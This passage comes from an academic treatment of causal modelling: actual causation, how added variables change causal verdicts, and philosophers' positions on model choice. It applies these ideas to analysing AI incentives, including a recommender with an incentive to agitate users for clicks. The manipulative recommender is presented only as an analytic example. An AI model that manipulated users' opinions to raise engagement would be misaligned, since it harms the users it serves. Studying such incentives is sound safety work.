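If utilities obey this condition, the total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on the variable and its children. Vassend uses this to construct influence diagrams, giving each variable that adds value of its own a value node with arrows from that variable and each of its children. The medical example has four such variables (symptom relief, the adverse reaction, the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare), so its diagram has four value nodes, and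 the total utility is their sum.

So the principle determines which arrows enter a value node, but the modeller has to specify which variables get one. The recipe also requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. If the modeller left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would still matter to the value of the drug, but the graph would not show why.

The thermometer's role still depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose people value a thermometer only for its correct readings. If the model includes both the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the thermometer adds no value once correctness is fixed, so correctness is the only value node. If the model includes only the thermometer, a good thermometer is still worth more than a bad one, so the thermometer is the value node.

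Vassend's condition also concerns how a rational agent's utilities should fit its causal beliefs. It could identify diagrams whose utilities don't fit their causal arrows, and Vassend suggests using it to narrow down the reward functions that might explain an agent's behaviour. But a company can reward a recommender for clicks, time on the site or both without changing the causal graph of its users.

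## How extra variables change verdicts about actual causes

When people ask what caused a particular accident, they are asking about *actual causation*. Such questions concern what has already happened, whereas incentive queries concern what an agent could gain from its influence. Answers about actual causation can depend heavily on which variables the modeller includes. Two models can agree on every counterfactual about the variables they share and still disagree about what caused what.

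### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Under the simplest test of causation, the but-for test, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts often use this test, but it fails in a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it, although most people would call her throw the cause.

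Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition repairs the test by applying it in altered circumstances. In the version that Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and a value for each of them, such that:
   - (a) if W has those values, some change to X prevents the outcome;
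   - (b) if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens when any or all of W have those values, even if any of the variables outside W are put back to their actual values.
3. No part of X = x would do on its own. (Otherwise, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, so did dropping it and sneezing.)

Condition 2(a) lets us switch off a backup such as Billy. Condition 2(b) checks that switching things off hasn't produced the outcome in a new way.

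The smallest model of the story has three variables: whether Suzy throws (ST), whether Billy throws (BT) and whether the bottle shatters (BS), with BS = ST or BT. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters exactly when Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. But Suzy and Billy are symmetric in this model, so Billy's throw counts as a cause too. That would be right if both rocks had hit at once, but the model is the same for that case and Hall's.

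Halpern therefore adds two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it while it is still intact:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Suzy's throw passes as before. To test Billy's, we suppose Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if Billy throws, which satisfies 2(a). But Billy's rock never actually hit an intact bottle, so 2(b) allows us to set BH back to 0. Neither rock then hits, the bottle survives, and Billy's throw fails 2(b). No other choice of W helps, so only Suzy's throw is a cause.

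Marginalising SH and BH recovers the three-variable model and preserves every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle. The verdict still changes because the definition quantifies over all the variables in the model. Condition 2 requires that *some* set W works, and 2(b) adds a check for every variable outside W. Adding a variable can therefore make something count as a cause or stop it from counting as one.

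There may also be more than one way to add variables. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a switch S connects a lamp C to battery A when S = 0 and to battery B when S = 1, so C = (A and not S) or (B and S). In a model with only these four variables, all equal to 1, the definition counts battery A as a cause of the light, even though the switch has disconnected it. Adding a variable for each battery's route to the lamp corrects this, much as adding BH did for Billy.

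But Halpern describes a second device with the same equation for C, in which B acts as the switch. When B = 1, the lamp is on if either A or S is 1, and when B = 0, it is on only if A = 1 and S = 0. If the modeller adds variables for these two routes, A = 1 is a cause. Someone who knows only the equation for C can't tell which refinement is right without looking inside the device.

### A verdict that never settles

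Adding variables that change the story, such as a second way for Billy's throw to break the bottle, could easily produce any verdict. Halpern excludes this by considering only *conservative extensions*. A larger model is a conservative extension of a smaller one if it has the same exogenous variables and if fixing all but one of the smaller model's variables always gives the remaining one the same value in both models. Halpern proves, by working through the variables in causal order, that the two models then agree on every counterfactual about the smaller model's variables.

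Even so, Halpern constructs an endless sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the verdict on whether A = 1 is a cause of B = 1 keeps alternating. In the first model, A and B are unrelated and both equal 1. The next model adds a variable X, which also equals 1, and makes B equal 0 if A and X are both 0. With X held at 0, B depends on A, so A = 1 is now a cause. The third model adds Y, a copy of X, and makes B equal 0 if A = 1 while X and Y differ. With A = 1, holding X at 0 and resetting Y to 1 now makes B equal 0, so condition 2(b) fails and A = 1 is no longer a cause. Adding another such pair of variables repeats the cycle.

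The same thing happens if we extend another of Halpern's examples, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, nobody poisons it, and the person survives.

| Variable added | The person survives if | Is the antidote a cause of survival? |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | in any case | no |
| First poison | there is no first poison, or there is antidote | yes |
| First poison neutralised | the first poison is absent or neutralised | no |
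| Second poison | the same holds, and there is no second poison or there is antidote | yes |
| Second poison neutralised | each poison is absent or neutralised | no |

In the second row, we can suppose that someone had poisoned the coffee, and survival would then have depended on the antidote. In the third row, we can suppose the same but put "neutralised" back to its actual value. No poison was actually neutralised, so the person dies and 2(b) fails. The verdict keeps changing even though nobody actually poisons the coffee and the models agree on every variable they share.

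*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a simpler definition, which allows W to be held only at its actual values. Under that definition, the antidote is never a cause on its own in these models. But in the second and fourth rows it is *part* of a cause, together with the absence of the latest poison. In the other rows it isn't, so the verdict still alternates, though in a weaker form.

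### What normality adds

The second row of the table has the same form as the three-variable rock-throwing model. The person survives if there is no poison or an antidote is present, and the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. Yet people readily call a throw a cause of the shattering and are reluctant to call the antidote a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude from examples like this that a definition of actual causation needs more than the structural equations.

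They add a ranking of situations by normality. The altered situation in 2(a), where the outcome doesn't happen, must now be at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so the antidote is not a cause in the second row.

With this requirement, Halpern proves that, under two assumptions, a single event that isn't a cause can't become one in a conservative extension. The first is that the extension doesn't change how situations described by the old variables compare in normality with the actual one. The second is that a situation is never as normal as the actual one if a new variable doesn't take the value its equation gives it.

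To see why, suppose an event that is not a cause in the smaller model becomes one in the larger model. Some altered situation must make it a cause. If every new variable in that situation has the value its equation gives it, then fixing the new variables had no effect, and the same changes to the old variables would have made the event a cause in the smaller model, which contradicts the assumption. If some new variable departs from its equation, the situation is too abnormal to count, so it can't make the event a cause. A cause can still become a non-cause, as Billy's throw did, but it can't then become a cause again.

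Verdicts about combinations of events are slightly less stable. A pair may fail to be a cause only because one of its members is a cause by itself, which violates condition 3. If a new variable disqualifies that member, the pair can become a cause, and another variable can then disqualify the pair. Halpern proves that the reverse pattern, from cause to non-cause and back, is impossible under the same assumptions.

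Halpern concedes that the assumption about new variables is strong, as it amounts to treating whatever values those variables actually took as normal. That seems reasonable when the new variables represent poisoners who never turn up. It is less reasonable when a new variable records that a safety alarm was switched off that day, because a situation with the alarm on would be more normal than the real one.

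The theorem makes verdicts more stable by adding a normality ranking, but people can also disagree about that ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock list statistical frequency, social convention and moral obligation among the things that "normal" can mean, and point out that a modeller now has to justify the ranking as well as the variables.

### Paths and simplifications

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest that new variables don't affect verdicts unless they change the "topology" of the paths. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire, and both occur. The model has two directed paths into the fire, and adding a variable for a small brush fire along one of them doesn't change the verdicts. In the rock-throwing case, by contrast, the new variables turn two paths into three, because Suzy's hit now also affects the bottle through Billy's.

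They offer this as an intuition and leave the mathematics to future work. The other examples fit it. Adding variables for the two routes in Spohn's lamp turns three paths into four, and each new variable in the coffee story adds a path to survival. But a modeller can use the suggestion only to identify safe changes, not to predict which new paths will alter a verdict.

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) starts instead from the purpose of statements about actual causes, which Beckers takes to be communicating and learning a causal model. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome might have been different without it in some *structural simplification* of the true model. Beckers simplifies a model by deleting arrows, and each deletion must leave one variable with no remaining path to another. A variable that loses a parent may then take any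 value it could have taken under some value of that parent. The remaining parents' actual values must still guarantee what actually happened.

In the five-variable model of the rocks, we can delete the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. The bottle is then certain to shatter if Suzy's rock hits it, and may or may not shatter otherwise. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause in the full model, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Nor is it a cause in any permitted simplification, because each one leaves no path from his throw to the bottle.

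Beckers also gives a case where the new definition is more stable than an older one of his. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw and Billy shatters the bottle. If we add a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, her failure to throw becomes a cause of the shattering under the old definition but not under the new one. But the new definition's verdicts still depend on which variables the model includes. In the three-variable model, we can delete either child's arrow to the bottle, so both throws are causes. The verdicts in the coffee models also alternate as before. The "true model" determines the equations for a given set of variables, but not which variables to use.

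### Why the incentive queries are different

None of the four incentive queries uses actual causation. They compare expected utilities, or ask how a decision or a utility would respond to an intervention. They don't search through the rest of the model for a set W that makes the answer come out "yes", so the endless alternation has nothing to work on. (Value of control can change when a modeller adds variables, but only because it depends on which parents the controlled variable has.)

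For example, suppose someone pays Billy 1 if the bottle shatters, and Suzy is certain to throw and hit. Billy's throw is an actual cause of the shattering in the three-variable model but not in the five-variable one. But in both models the bottle shatters whatever Billy does, so he has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the shattering.

Blame is similarly protected. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner divide moral responsibility into actual causation, blameworthiness and intention, and they say that one could replace their definition of causation without affecting the other two. The blameworthiness of an action a for an outcome φ, compared with an alternative a′, starts from how much likelier a makes the outcome:

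$\delta = \max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \mid do(a)) - P(\varphi \mid do(a'))\big)$

They reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more, and then take the highest result over all alternatives. In one of their examples, six people die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of 0.2. Ignoring costs, an agent who leaves the lever alone has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

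These probabilities describe the results of interventions, so a conservative extension leaves δ unchanged. If Billy is certain that Suzy will break the bottle, his blameworthiness for the breakage is 0 in both models, and the same holds for Suzy if she is certain that Billy will. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and propose assessing the group as a single agent before dividing the blame. The instability therefore affects responsibility by changing who counts as a cause of the harm, but it does not change this measure of blame.

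### Intention

Verdicts about intention are less stable, for a reason unrelated to actual causation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends to affect a set of variables if some alternative action would be at least as good as the chosen one, provided those variables were guaranteed the values they have under the chosen action, and no smaller set would do. The agent then intends to affect each variable in the set. *The Reasons that Agents Act* refines this definition to cover particular outcomes in particular circumstances.

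Ward and colleagues prove from their definition of intention that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. The proof uses only the but-for test, without altering any circumstances, so the alternating verdicts don't undermine it. The result also implies that an agent can't intend what it can't influence. For example, if users of a recommender sometimes fall asleep with the app running, the recommender doesn't intentionally cause the watch time that follows, but under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it can count as intending that watch time.

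The weak point is the requirement that no smaller set would be enough. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, studying lowers a student's utility by 1 but brings good grades, worth 10, which in turn bring a job, also worth 10. Studying is therefore worth 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20, so guaranteeing grades alone removes the reason to study. Guaranteeing only the job isn't enough, because not studying would then be worth just 10. Since grades are enough on their own, adding the job makes the set larger than necessary. By this definition, the student intends to get good grades but not a job.

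We can add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and make that accomplishment worth 10. Guaranteeing both accomplishment and the job removes the reason to study, but guaranteeing only one of them doesn't, so in this model the student *does* intend to get a job. The two models match on everything they share, including the student's utility. The definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* gives the same two answers. The ICI on the job doesn't change between the models, because in both, the student's utility would be 9 instead of 19 if the job took the value it would have had without studying.

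Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's other example of this dependence is less convincing. An agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five people. In a model with separate variables for the hit and the death, where the hit stops the trolley, the agent intends the hit but not the death. In a model with only the death, where the death stops the trolley, the agent intends the death. But if the man survived, the trolley would still stop in the first model and not in the second, so the models can't both be accurate.

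The verdict also depends on which alternatives the analyst compares. Suppose someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that intention has the same graphical criterion as an ICI, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. A diagram without such a path rules out both, but where there is a path, either can be present without the other. The student has an ICI on the job in both models but intends to get it in only one. The recommender that agitates users about both politics and football had an ICI on their combined opinion but not on their opinion about either topic. It does intend to agitate them about politics, because if they were guaranteed to be agitated about politics,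 neutral posts would earn just as many clicks as provocative ones. The same is true of football. The two negative ICI verdicts gave the engineer no warning of this, but checking for intention would have.

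## Philosophical positions on the choice of causal model

Philosophers disagree about how to interpret causal verdicts that change with the model. Some accept *model relativity*, the thesis that some causal claims are true or false only relative to a choice of causal model. Others restrict which models count, or look for a definition of causation that gives the same verdict in all of them.

The philosophers below do not discuss causal influence diagrams (CIDs), so what their positions imply about incentives is an inference. Two earlier cases are useful for drawing it:

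- *Models A and B:* Users' agitation causes clicks in model A and is a by-product of the posts in model B, so only model A has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on users' opinions. At least one of the models is false.
- *The complaints example:* Provocative posts (D) raise both time on the site (X1) and complaints (X2), and utility is 0.1·D + X1 − X2. There is an ICI on each variable but none on the pair, and both descriptions are accurate.

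### Objective equations, chosen variables

Halpern and Pearl held that causation is relative to a model. In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, the modeller chooses the variables, and the world then determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. No set of variables is uniquely correct. The choice is partly subjective, and so are the judgements of actual causation that depend on it.

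Their best argument is that people who agree about the equations still name different causes. After a serious traffic accident, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, while an educator might blame poor driving lessons, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate each. Norms also influence these judgements. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens. Participants were more likely to treat taking a pen as a cause when a professor did it than when an assistant did.

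Halpern and Hitchcock raise the objection that their own account gives modellers enough freedom to reach any verdict. The account ranks situations by normality, so a modeller could deny any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every relevant alternative. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that modellers have to justify their choices. For example, a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to defend the model behind the argument, and the opposing lawyer needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Badly chosen variables can be criticised for giving wrong or misleading predictions about interventions.

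Halpern and Hitchcock offer several rules for choosing variables:

- Variables need enough values. Suppose a stuck door opens only if someone gives it a solid push. "Solid push" and "no solid push" are then enough to predict whether it opens. But if any push at all sets off an alarm, the model needs a third value for a normal push.
- Different variables should not stand for logically related events. If one variable is whether Martha says "hello" and another is whether she says it loudly, no one can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes".
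- The values of a single variable should exclude one another. A variable with the values "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" breaks this rule, because both rocks could hit. It also can't represent neither of them hitting.
- A variable's values may presuppose something. If a variable records whether Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on, both values presuppose that he was born. A model with this variable can't show that his birth caused his death.
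- Events at different times may need different variables. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will start a forest fire. With a single variable for "fire", the fire prevents the trip and the trip causes the fire, so the equations have no solution. Separate variables for May and June solve the problem.

These rules still leave room for different verdicts. Suppose an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right one, and the tracks rejoin before the station. In a model with only the switch and the arrival, throwing the switch can't be a cause of the arrival, because the train would have arrived anyway. If the modeller adds variables for whether each track is blocked, the switch can count as a cause, since the train's arrival would have depended on it had the right track been blocked.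 (A normality ranking can reverse this verdict again.)

Models A and B have the same variables and differ only in the equation for clicks, which is an objective part of the model, so an analyst who relies on the false model is wrong about the ICI on opinion. In the complaints example, the analysts chose different variables. Halpern and Hitchcock would presumably accept both verdicts if each analyst stated and defended that choice.

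Their rules do constrain the analysts. The pair can't appear in the same model as time on the site, because the two are logically related. The pair also needs all four combinations as values. An analyst might include only "both low" and "both high", the only combinations that occur in normal operation, but that model couldn't represent the operator removing the complaints form.

### Causes relative to a set of variables

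James Woodward's *interventionism* defines causes by what would happen under interventions. *Interventionism Defended* (McCain 2015) gives two relevant definitions from Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. X is a *direct cause* of Y with respect to a set of variables V if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while interventions held every other variable in V fixed. X is a *contributing cause* of Y with respect to V if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off that chain were held fixed.

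Whether one variable directly causes another depends on the variable set V. In model A, posts are a direct cause of clicks relative to the set {posts, clicks}. If we add opinion to the set, posts are no longer a direct cause, because clicks don't respond to posts once opinion is fixed. Posts are still a contributing cause through opinion.

Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that contributing causation is also relative to V, since its definition mentions V. Whether one thing causes another would then depend on an investigator's perspective. Woodward replied in 2008 that the definition only specifies when X is *correctly represented* as a contributing cause with respect to V. X is a contributing cause *simpliciter*, meaning without reference to any particular set of variables, if it is correctly represented as one with respect to at least one set.

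Strevens answered that this works only if relativised causation is *monotonic*, so that a cause relative to one set of variables is also a cause relative to every larger set. Otherwise a crude set could make something a cause simpliciter even though a more detailed set showed that it wasn't.

Strevens argued that monotonicity fails because the definition of an intervention refers to causes. An intervention on X must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Adding variables to the model can reveal such a route, so that a manipulation no longer counts as an intervention. If X's status as a cause of Y depended on that manipulation, X may no longer count as a cause of Y.

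In Strevens's example, an experimenter wants to know whether drinking bottled water causes heart disease, and gets people to drink more of it by feeding them salty food. The salt hardens their arteries, so heart disease rises along with water consumption. Strevens claims that if the set of variables leaves out artery hardening, salty food counts as an intervention on water consumption, and water consumption counts as a cause of heart disease. When artery hardening is added to the set, neither is true.

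McCain replies that salty food isn't an intervention even in the small set {salt, water, heart disease}. If an experimenter holds water consumption fixed and varies salt, heart disease changes, so salt affects heart disease by a route that bypasses water.

Strevens also gives a harder version, in which salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine, and the wine offsets the harm from the salt. McCain proposes giving people salty food, a fixed amount of water and nothing else to drink. This experiment is flawed because taking away the wine also intervenes on a variable outside the set. McCain's other proposal avoids this flaw by leaving the wine available but making people drink so much water that they don't drink the wine.

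McCain then argues more generally that adding variables never reveals a new route from a manipulation to Y. This is false if two effects cancel exactly. Suppose provocative posts bring in no money directly, so that utility in the complaints example is just X1 − X2. In a model with only posts and utility, posts are not a cause of utility, because utility is always 0. But if we add time on the site to the model and hold it fixed, provocative posts lower utility through complaints.

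Cases like this don't support Strevens's conclusion, though. If a manipulation makes no difference to Y whenever X is held fixed, any change it produces in Y when X is free to vary must come through X. X therefore affects Y, even if the manipulation has hidden side effects.

McCain's defence is less secure if the variable set doesn't include the manipulation. The set {water, heart disease} has no variable for salt, so relative to that set there is no fact about what salt causes. Woodward could rule out the salty food by appealing to unrelativised causation, but Strevens doubts that defining unrelativised causation in terms of other unrelativised causal facts removes the relativity. McCain grants that it is unclear whether such a definition can do so.

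Applied to models A and B, Woodward's account implies that there is a fact about whether agitation causes clicks. Leaving opinion out of the model doesn't change that fact. If agitation doesn't cause clicks, the recommender has no ICI on opinion.

In the complaints example, time on the site, complaints, and the two taken as a pair are all contributing causes of utility in the unqualified sense. Setting the pair to high time and no complaints would raise utility from 0.1 to 1.1. There is still no ICI on the pair, because an ICI depends only on how a different decision would have changed the pair, and the effects of that change on utility cancel.

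We also don't need Woodward's device of quantifying over variable sets to keep ICIs from being relative to a variable set, since they persist when other variables are correctly added or removed. The two analysts get different answers because they are asking about different variables, so their answers don't conflict.

### Better and worse variables

Even if causation itself doesn't depend on our choice of variables, some choices are more useful than others. In a 2016 paper on this problem, Woodward treats variables as means to an end, and the end he considers is causal representation and explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists Woodward's seven criteria, which recommend variables that:

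1. are well-defined targets for interventions;
2. have unambiguous effects on other variables when someone manipulates them;
3. can in principle be manipulated independently of the values of other variables;
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, under which a variable's direct causes screen it off from everything it doesn't affect;
5. allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
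6. have causal relationships that stay stable when background conditions change;
7. give a graph that accurately represents causal dependencies.

Total cholesterol fails the first two, as the conflicting diet experiments showed. This doesn't rule out every variable that adds quantities together. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* examines when a variable is suitable as a cause *relative to a variable set*, so a variable that misleads in one study might be acceptable in another.

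For models A and B, only the seventh criterion matters, since the models have the same variables and one of their graphs is inaccurate. The pair in the complaints example is unlike total cholesterol because each of its values fixes both time and complaints, so it passes the first two criteria, as the separate variables do. If the operator can reduce complaints without affecting time, the third criterion is a reason to keep the two variables separate. But a pair with all four values can also represent that intervention, so the criteria don't rule out either description.

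Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism constrains the choice of variables too weakly. Interventionism was supposed to explain why a high-level explanation, such as a criminal's anger, is sometimes better than a detailed physical one. She argues that, by interventionist standards, either high-level explanations are never better or the best explanations are so abstract that they are almost empty. Incentive analysts face a similar choice between "the user's opinion", "the user's opinion about football" and still finer variables.

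Rice raises a different objection, that Woodward's criteria help only when the aim is causal explanation. This matters less here, because incentive analysis does have a causal aim. Rice's positive proposal is more relevant. Scientists have to build models from the measurements, data and mathematical techniques they have, a constraint Rice calls the "tyranny of availability". Rice therefore proposes that we conclude only that a model's variables are the best *of those available*. A company whose logs record posts and clicks will tend to draw a diagram with those two variables, whether or not users' opinions matter.

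### Restricting which models count

Another way to resist model relativity is to say that only some models are *apt*, meaning suitable for reading off causes. Hitchcock proposed in 2001 that a suitable model must at least imply no false counterfactuals. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald (2025) divides any such theory into a recipe for reading actual causes off an apt model and an account of what makes a model apt. Philosophers have worked mostly on the recipe.

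McDonald argues that *structural isomorphs*, situations that share the same equations but seem to have different causes, make an account of aptness urgent. Halpern and Hitchcock use their normality ranking to distinguish one such pair, the simplest models of the rock-throwers and the coffee. McDonald objects that this brings norms into the metaphysics, which gives anyone who thinks causation is part of the objective world a reason to seek another solution. If one of the two models leaves out something essential, we can attribute the problem to that model and do without the norms.

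In the coffee story, for example, the antidote stopped counting as a cause once the model included a variable for whether any poison was neutralised. A theory that required this variable would give the intuitive verdict without ranking anything by normality. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer also argued in 2017 that philosophers can do without such rankings if they are more careful about which models are apt. They point out, in a line quoted in McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, that a model is a representation, so one can ask whether it is faithful to reality.

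It is hard to say which structure is essential without first looking at the verdict. Adding a second possible poison to the model reverses the verdict on the antidote again, so a theory of aptness also has to explain why we shouldn't add it. One option is a rule that excludes possibilities too remote to take seriously, but such a rule is close to a normality ranking unless remoteness has a purely objective meaning, such as low probability.

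For models A and B, requiring accuracy is enough to exclude the false model and the ICI conclusion drawn from it. The complaints example needs a stronger requirement because both descriptions are accurate. Someone with an apt-model view might say that the pair hides two opposing effects and so leaves out essential structure. The conclusions about ICIs on time and complaints would then be the ones that count.

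This doesn't justify always preferring finer variables. An engineer who always trusted the finer model would find the incentives in the complaints example but miss the incentive in the politics and football example, where only the coarser model has an ICI. If there are apt models for incentive analysis, which models are apt probably depends on whether we want to know about the parts or the whole.

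### Verdicts that survive removing a variable

Gallow (2021), in *A model-invariant theory of causation*, puts the requirement on the theory of causation instead of the model. Removing an inessential variable from a model must not change what the theory implies about whether C caused E.

Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, explains why this is hard to achieve. On a natural first definition, C *produces* E if an uninterrupted process carries non-inertial states from C to E. Roughly, a state is inertial if it would persist when nothing disturbed it. But whether C produces E in this sense can change when we add or remove inessential variables that lie along the process or feed into it. Gallow therefore treats causation as a generalisation of production that doesn't change in this way. On this theory, a cause transmits deviant, or non-inertial, behaviour to its effect.

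The requirement is appealing because every model leaves out some detail. If leaving out a trivial detail could change the verdict on whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle, we would have to wonder how much any verdict depended on the modeller's choices.

Gallow's theory has the drawback of needing more information than the equations contain, because someone has to say which states are deviant. McDonald counts it among the theories that bring norms into the metaphysics. A defender could reply that inertia needn't depend on norms, since a bottle stays whole until something hits it, regardless of what anyone thinks is normal. A recommender's inertial state is less obvious. It could be showing neutral posts, showing nothing, or continuing to show whatever it showed yesterday.

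In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther suggest that Gallow's theory may be the high point of the counterfactual approach. They treat it as the strongest rival to their own analysis but conclude that theirs fits our causal judgements better.

ICIs have this kind of invariance without needing a distinction between normal and deviant states. But we can't infer from invariance under removal how to treat merging. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, considers the more general case of two models with different variables, and calls them equivalent if they agree on all the "essential" causal information that their common variables can express. The two models of the complaints example share only posts and utility. They agree about how posts affect utility, so they would plausibly count as equivalent, yet an analyst can use them to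 answer different questions about incentives.

Models A and B are identical when opinion is left out, so invariance also does not help an analyst whose model omits opinion to choose between them. An invariant theory guarantees only that removing opinion does not change the verdict about whether posts cause clicks.

### Causes from an agent's standpoint

Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that causation is a "secondary quality", somewhat like colour. On a common view, something is red if it would look red to a normal observer under normal conditions. Menzies and Price hold that C causes E if bringing about C would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* places them in the same broad tradition as Woodward, who also connects causation with manipulation and control.

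This view explains why we distinguish causes from correlations. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but nobody can start a storm by moving the needle. A creature that watched the world but never acted on it might have little use for the distinction.

Woodward finds the view implausibly subjective. Menzies and Price considered the related problem of causes that no agent can bring about, such as the movements of the Earth's crust that cause earthquakes. They replied that these cases resemble others in which agents can bring about the cause. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) responds to Woodward by arguing that their accounts are closer than Woodward believes and that Price's has some advantages where they differ. He concedes that his account lacks some elements that Woodward rightly stresses.

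The comparison with colour also helps answer the charge that causation is subjective. Even if redness depends on how human eyes work, I can't make a tomato green by deciding that it is. Likewise, causation could depend on what it is like to be an agent in general without depending on any one agent's opinion.

This view's implications for models A and B depend on whose actions count. The recommender can only choose posts, and both models predict the same effects from that choice. If causes were relative to the recommender's own options, as in Heckerman and Shachter's definition, there would be no fact about which model was right, and so no fact about the ICI on opinion. But the reply about earthquakes suggests that Menzies and Price wouldn't restrict causes so narrowly. If somebody could calm users down while they were looking at provocative posts, or if the situation resembled one in which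 somebody could, calming users either would or wouldn't reduce clicks. One of the models would therefore be false, and its conclusion about the incentive would be unsupported.

Perspectivalism supports keeping both descriptions in the complaints example. The recommender's posts change time and complaints together, so the verdict on the pair suits a decision about which posts to show. An operator who can also remove the complaints form can change complaints alone, so the separate variables are the useful ones for that operator.

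## The analyst's model and the agent's own model

All four incentive concepts refer to the best policies in the diagram the analyst has drawn. A real agent may not follow such a policy, because it was trained too briefly or acts on beliefs about cause and effect that differ from the diagram. In their Alignment Forum essay, Everitt and colleagues list other forces that shape behaviour besides incentives, including limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment.

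An agent can do well with a false causal model as long as circumstances resemble training. One example is the version of models A and B in which provocative posts also put some readers off. The click rate is 0.5 + 0.3·O − 0.1·D in model A, where agitation causes clicks, and 0.5 + 0.2·D in model B, where it doesn't. Opinion follows the posts throughout training, so a recommender that acts on either model shows provocative posts and gets a click rate of 0.7.

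If the company finds a way to keep users calm whatever they see, model A predicts a click rate of 0.5 for neutral posts and 0.4 for provocative ones, while model B still predicts 0.5 and 0.7. A recommender that acts on model A then switches to neutral posts, but one that acts on model B doesn't. If model A is true and the recommender acts on model B, an analyst who knows that model A is true and assumes that the recommender is optimal will wrongly predict a switch.

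If model A is true, training favours provocative posts partly because they agitate people, whatever the recommender has learned about agitation. But to predict what the recommender will do after a change, the analyst needs to know what model it has learned.

### What behaviour reveals about the agent's model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer can use an agent's past behaviour to predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's decisions in training. The model may be wrong about the effects of other interventions.

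In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient's blood pressure Z also affects the outcome. In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues give two models of how these patients would respond. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 0. Both models fit all the training data, so an observer can't tell which one the AI has.

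The data leave this open because only 40% of the patients in training had Z = 1. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. Nothing in the data shows how the other 60% would have responded if their blood pressure had been different. So after the change, treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its highest possible success rate is below the other's lowest. This is easier if most patients in training already had the value that the second drug produces, or if the agent has also trained in environments where someone intervened on blood pressure.

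If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Behaviour also can't show whether the agent believes its decisions are counterfactually fair. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with an internal model in which changing a person's group makes no difference to expected utility.

### Acting on the wrong graph

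Economists have studied people who act on mistaken causal graphs. Ran Spiegler brought causal graphs into economics in 2016. His agents know the true frequencies in their data but combine them according to a graph that may be wrong, then choose the action that looks best. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys the research since 2016.

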